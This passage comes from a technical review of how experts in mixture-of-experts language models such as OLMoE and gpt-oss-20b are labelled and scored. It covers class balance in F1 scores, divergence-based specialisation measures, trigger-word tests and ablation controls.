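These scores cover a very small part of each expert's work. The 40 passages are about one in 1,560 of the sample, while an average OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of the two million tokens. An expert could have one clear theme in its strongest outputs and many unrelated uses elsewhere.

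A high score also doesn't mean that the label describes one thing, since a label such as "French text or prime numbers" could score perfectly. One ERNIE label combines parts of species names with the word "created" in Wikipedia metadata. Another combines the preposition "for" with digits in mathematical expressions. Some labels explicitly describe lexical specialisation. In layer 25 of ERNIE's 28 layers, one expert's label describes tokens that start with "ag" or "mag", and another's describes the letter "j".

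Labels can also be too narrow. Herbst and colleagues examined five failed labels, including one that described an OLMoE expert as predicting verbs of achievement and overcoming. The scorer accepted only one of the ten positive passages, because the others contained ordinary verbs such as "pull", "call" and "raise". The label had a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18. The language model that wrote the label had correctly identified the grammatical pattern, but a few striking words led it to limit the label to a meaning that most of the expert's verbs don't have.

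### Why the same method scored above 0.8 and below 0.4

Lasy and colleagues compared this labelling method with their own, which starts from the 45 SAE latents that best explain each expert's selection. For each latent, a language model reads passages where the latent is active, including some where the router selects the expert and some where it doesn't. The language model then writes one description covering all the patterns it finds. They also tested a simple token lookup, which predicts that an expert is active if any highlighted token is among the 100 tokens most often routed to it.

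| Method | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions from SAE latents | 0.492 | 0.602 |
| Herbst and colleagues' labels | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| Token lookup | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Always answering "active" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

On OLMoE, the labels did worse than the token lookup. Lasy and colleagues found that 19% of the labels were so narrow that they scored zero, so the rest must have averaged about 0.38, slightly better than the lookup.

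The scores are much lower than the original ones partly because the two tests have different class balances. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so always answering "active" would give an F1 of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positives and 85 negatives per expert, so the same strategy would give 0.26. Suppose a scorer using an expert's label accepts 80% of positives and 20% of negatives. Its F1 would be 0.80 in the balanced test and 0.55 in the unbalanced one. Class balance could therefore account for much of the gap, but probably not for a score as low as 0.305.

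Class balance can even change which method scores highest. Lasy and colleagues report average precision and recall for three kinds of description on gpt-oss-20b. The last two columns of this table show the F1 estimated from those averages at each balance.

| Description based on | Precision | Recall | F1 with 15% positives | F1 with 50% positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent pairs of tokens | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
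| Whole passages | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| SAE latents | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

Descriptions based on whole passages are broad, so they match most positives but also about a third of negatives. These false matches barely lower their score when the test has few negatives, so the descriptions rank first, but they rank last when it has many. Neither balance is correct for every purpose, but a ranking that depends on the balance is weak evidence of whether experts have a single meaning.

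The tests also used different passages. Herbst and colleagues took their positives from the expert's strongest contributions. Lasy and colleagues drew theirs from all passages with at least one token routed to the expert, so their test covers much more of what the expert does. Their negatives were passages in which the router never selected the expert. Such passages may be unusual, since an average expert would be absent from only 1.4% of 32-token passages if the router chose experts independently for each token.

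The instructions to the scorer differed too. Herbst and colleagues asked whether the highlighted tokens fit the label. Lasy and colleagues asked for a rating from 0 to 4, warned the scorer against false positives, and counted ratings of 2 or more as a match. They told the scorer to give a 1 to a token that merely appeared in the description. They also used different language models, Claude Sonnet 5 to write the descriptions and GPT-5.6 Luna to score them.

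To check the scorer, Lasy and colleagues had two people judge each of 150 examples from one gpt-oss layer. The scorer agreed with a person 86% of the time, and the two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Corrected for chance, these figures were 0.60 and 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. The scorer is about as consistent as a person, but people often disagree about whether a passage fits a description.

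The higher scores for descriptions based on latents are not evidence that experts have a single meaning, because these descriptions can list several unrelated patterns, while the prompt of Herbst and colleagues asks for one short hypothesis. As Lasy and colleagues increased the number of latents from one, scores on gpt-oss-20b rose steeply at first and then more slowly. Going from 25 to 45 latents added about 90 tokens to the description and only 0.03 to the score. These results are consistent with experts having several roles, but one broad role could also need many narrow latents to describe. A more direct test for a single meaning would compare the best one-concept description with the best unrestricted one, using the same passages and scorer.

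### Distance from the layer average

Herbst and colleagues also used a measure that needs no written labels. They grouped the model's vocabulary into clusters of tokens with similar vectors in the unembedding matrix, then compared each expert's distribution over the clusters with the average for its layer. If $P_i(c)$ is expert $i$'s share of tokens in cluster $c$ and $Q(c)$ is the layer average, the score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

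$$S_i=\frac12\sum_c P_i(c)\log_2\frac{P_i(c)}{M(c)}+\frac12\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)},\qquad M=\frac{P_i+Q}{2}.$$

The formula gives 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no clusters in common. Routing specialisation is the value for the tokens the expert receives, and functional specialisation is the value for the tokens its output promotes, which are found with the logit lens.

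A small sample can look specialised by chance, especially with many clusters. If an expert receives 10,000 random tokens from 5,000 equally common clusters, it receives two per cluster on average, but none from some clusters and five from others. Its expected score is about 0.12, compared with almost zero for 10 clusters. Scores would therefore rise with the number of clusters even if the router assigned tokens at random. To correct for this, Herbst and colleagues subtracted the expected score of a simulated expert that draws the same number of tokens at random from the layer average.

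The correction works less well for functional specialisation. The simulation draws each token independently, but a real expert may promote the same few tokens thousands of times because its outputs are similar. An expert that consistently favours certain output tokens, even if they share no meaning, would therefore still score far above the random expert.

In OLMoE, routing specialisation was highest in some early layers and in the middle layers. Functional specialisation rose sharply in late layers and was much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts in late layers perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than cover broad subjects.

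To see what this rise can mean, suppose all clusters are equally common in the layer and each of 10 broad clusters contains 500 of the 5,000 narrow ones.

| What the expert promotes | Score with 10 clusters | Score with 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one broad cluster, evenly | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| One narrow cluster | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Five narrow clusters, each from a different broad cluster | 0.31 | 0.99 |

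The rise is evidence against experts that cover a broad subject evenly, because their scores would stay flat. But the expert with five unrelated roles has the steepest rise. A low score with 10 clusters and a high one with 5,000 could therefore come from a mixed expert like those Lasy and colleagues describe, or from an expert with a single narrow role whose broad cluster is common throughout the layer. The divergence shows that an expert's tokens are unusual, but not whether they share a single meaning.

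### Token clusters can hide lexical specialisation

Lexical specialisation can produce a high divergence. Each token has one vector in the unembedding matrix, so it belongs to the same cluster in every context. An expert that receives every use of "bank" therefore gets the same routing specialisation score as one that receives only the financial uses.

Finer clusters make this problem worse. Among the 5,000 clusters for OLMoE, one contains "bee", "bees", "Honey", "hone" and "Bee", and another contains variants of "texture", "GPU" and "shader". "Hone" is unrelated to bees, but it is the beginning of "honey". If every token had its own cluster, the score would measure only token preferences. The higher score at 5,000 clusters can therefore reflect a narrow task, a preference for particular spellings, or both.

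Herbst and colleagues describe an expert in layer 9 of OLMoE where these explanations compete. Its label, which scored 0.88, describes names and places from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African ones. But the expert responds to fragments such as "iy", "az" and "awa", and promotes similar-looking fragments. It was also active on "Guru" in the website name "GuruFocus". After examining it more closely, the researchers concluded that it recognises spelling patterns rather than meanings, so the label was misleading despite its high score.

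An expert can also have a specialised function without receiving specialised input. The expert that closes LaTeX brackets receives a mix of tokens close to the layer average, with a routing specialisation of only 0.065 at 5,000 clusters. But its functional specialisation is 0.349, and its label scored a perfect 1.0. Someone who studied only its input tokens would miss its most recognisable role.

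Another OLMoE expert has a label about the rules of role-playing games, and Herbst and colleagues call it an entire expert dedicated to this topic. But the router mostly sends it common words such as "and", "of" and "into", and its routing specialisation is at most 0.102. An average OLMoE expert receives one token in eight, while far less of ordinary text is about role-playing games. Unless the router rarely selects this expert, most of its tokens must come from other texts. The label may describe the expert's largest outputs well, but not what it does with most of its tokens.

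### Trigger words and target words

A label is more convincing if it predicts what an expert does on new text. Herbst and colleagues tested this on ten randomly chosen experts from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE. For each expert, a language model used only the label to write 20 short texts. Each text has a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the trigger is "the" and the target is "room".

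They then measured direct logit attribution, an estimate of how much the expert's output adds to the target word's score. To compute it, they applied a linear approximation of the model's final normalisation step to the output, then multiplied the result by the target word's vector in the unembedding matrix. They ranked all 64 experts in the layer by this estimate. In most of the texts written for an expert, that expert ranked first or among the top eight. On control texts written for other experts, the router didn't select it in 80% of cases.

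Some of these results are weaker than they appear. OLMoE runs eight experts per token, so any selected expert that raises the target's score must rank in the top eight. An average expert is absent from 87.5% of tokens, so the tested expert's absence from 80% of control texts doesn't show unusual selectivity. It is more informative that the router selected the expert for most of the matching texts, compared with a chance rate of one in eight. However, when a trigger spanned several tokens, the researchers used the token with the highest routing weight, which makes selection more likely.

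The test therefore adds evidence that labels predict routing on text outside the original sample. It doesn't show that an expert has no other role, because the texts cover only what its label mentions. It also doesn't separate meaning from spelling. For example, some texts for the layer 9 expert, such as "Tokyo, Japan" and "Narendra Modi", fit both its label and its preference for certain letter patterns.

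Attribution also estimates only what the expert adds directly to the target's score, not what would happen if the expert were removed. Other experts might compensate, or later layers might use the expert's output differently. Herbst and colleagues describe the test as confirming "the true causal mechanics of the model", but their impact statement recommends treating labels as tentative and checking them by removing experts and testing on unfamiliar text.

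### Controls for a sound measure

A test of whether an expert has a single meaning should start with a token-lookup baseline, which predicts from the token alone whether the expert is active. On gpt-oss-20b, this baseline scored close to one that always answers "active", so a description of the expert has to beat both. The test's negative examples should also include the same tokens as the positive ones, in contexts where the router doesn't select the expert. Lasy and colleagues gave contrasting examples of this kind, matched by latent, to the model that writes descriptions, but the negative examples in their scoring test highlight random tokens.

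Researchers would need many sentences for each sense of a word such as "bank", so that they could compare expert overlap within a sense and between senses. They would also need different words with related meanings, such as "lender" and "credit union". Ye and colleagues' count of distinct tokens for paths captures part of this, but only if the tokens are different words.

The examples should cover the whole range of the expert's activity. Researchers could sort the tokens an expert receives by the size of the expert's contribution, divide them into ten equal groups and score the description on each group. A description that scores 0.9 on the top group and no better than chance on the other nine explains the expert's activity only on the tokens where its contribution is largest.

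Researchers should also score each description on passages from a different expert, as Mankash and colleagues did with output coordinates. Many labels for layer 1 of OLMoE are nearly interchangeable, with several experts described as handling the middle parts of proper nouns and technical terms. If one expert's label fits another expert's passages equally well, the label doesn't capture what distinguishes either one.

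Finally, an intervention should test whether the description matches what the expert contributes to the model's output, because a plausible label doesn't guarantee that the model relies on the expert. Ternovtsii and Bilak blocked single experts in their small model. On suitable prompts, blocking an expert associated with time words reduced the probability of those words by 33.7%, and blocking one associated with places reduced the probability of place words by 23.2%. Blocking experts associated with numbers and with connecting words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them for the test prompts.

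Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because, with 1,024 experts per layer, a random one is unlikely to be running. A better control would block another expert that was active on the same token. Each expert is a single neuron, which also limits what the result implies for experts with hundreds or thousands of neurons. When Ternovtsii and Bilak read the words that each expert promotes, they rated only about 15% of the experts as clear specialists and 65% as moderately polysemantic, even though they call the experts monosemantic by construction.

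To test whether an expert has a single meaning, researchers would also have to measure how removing it affects the loss on text that its description doesn't cover. Suppose a description covers 5% of an expert's tokens, and removing the expert raises the loss by 0.20 on those tokens and by 0.02 on the rest. The other 95% of tokens then account for about two thirds of the total increase in loss. Most of what the expert contributes therefore lies outside its description, even though its effect per token is ten times as large where the description applies.
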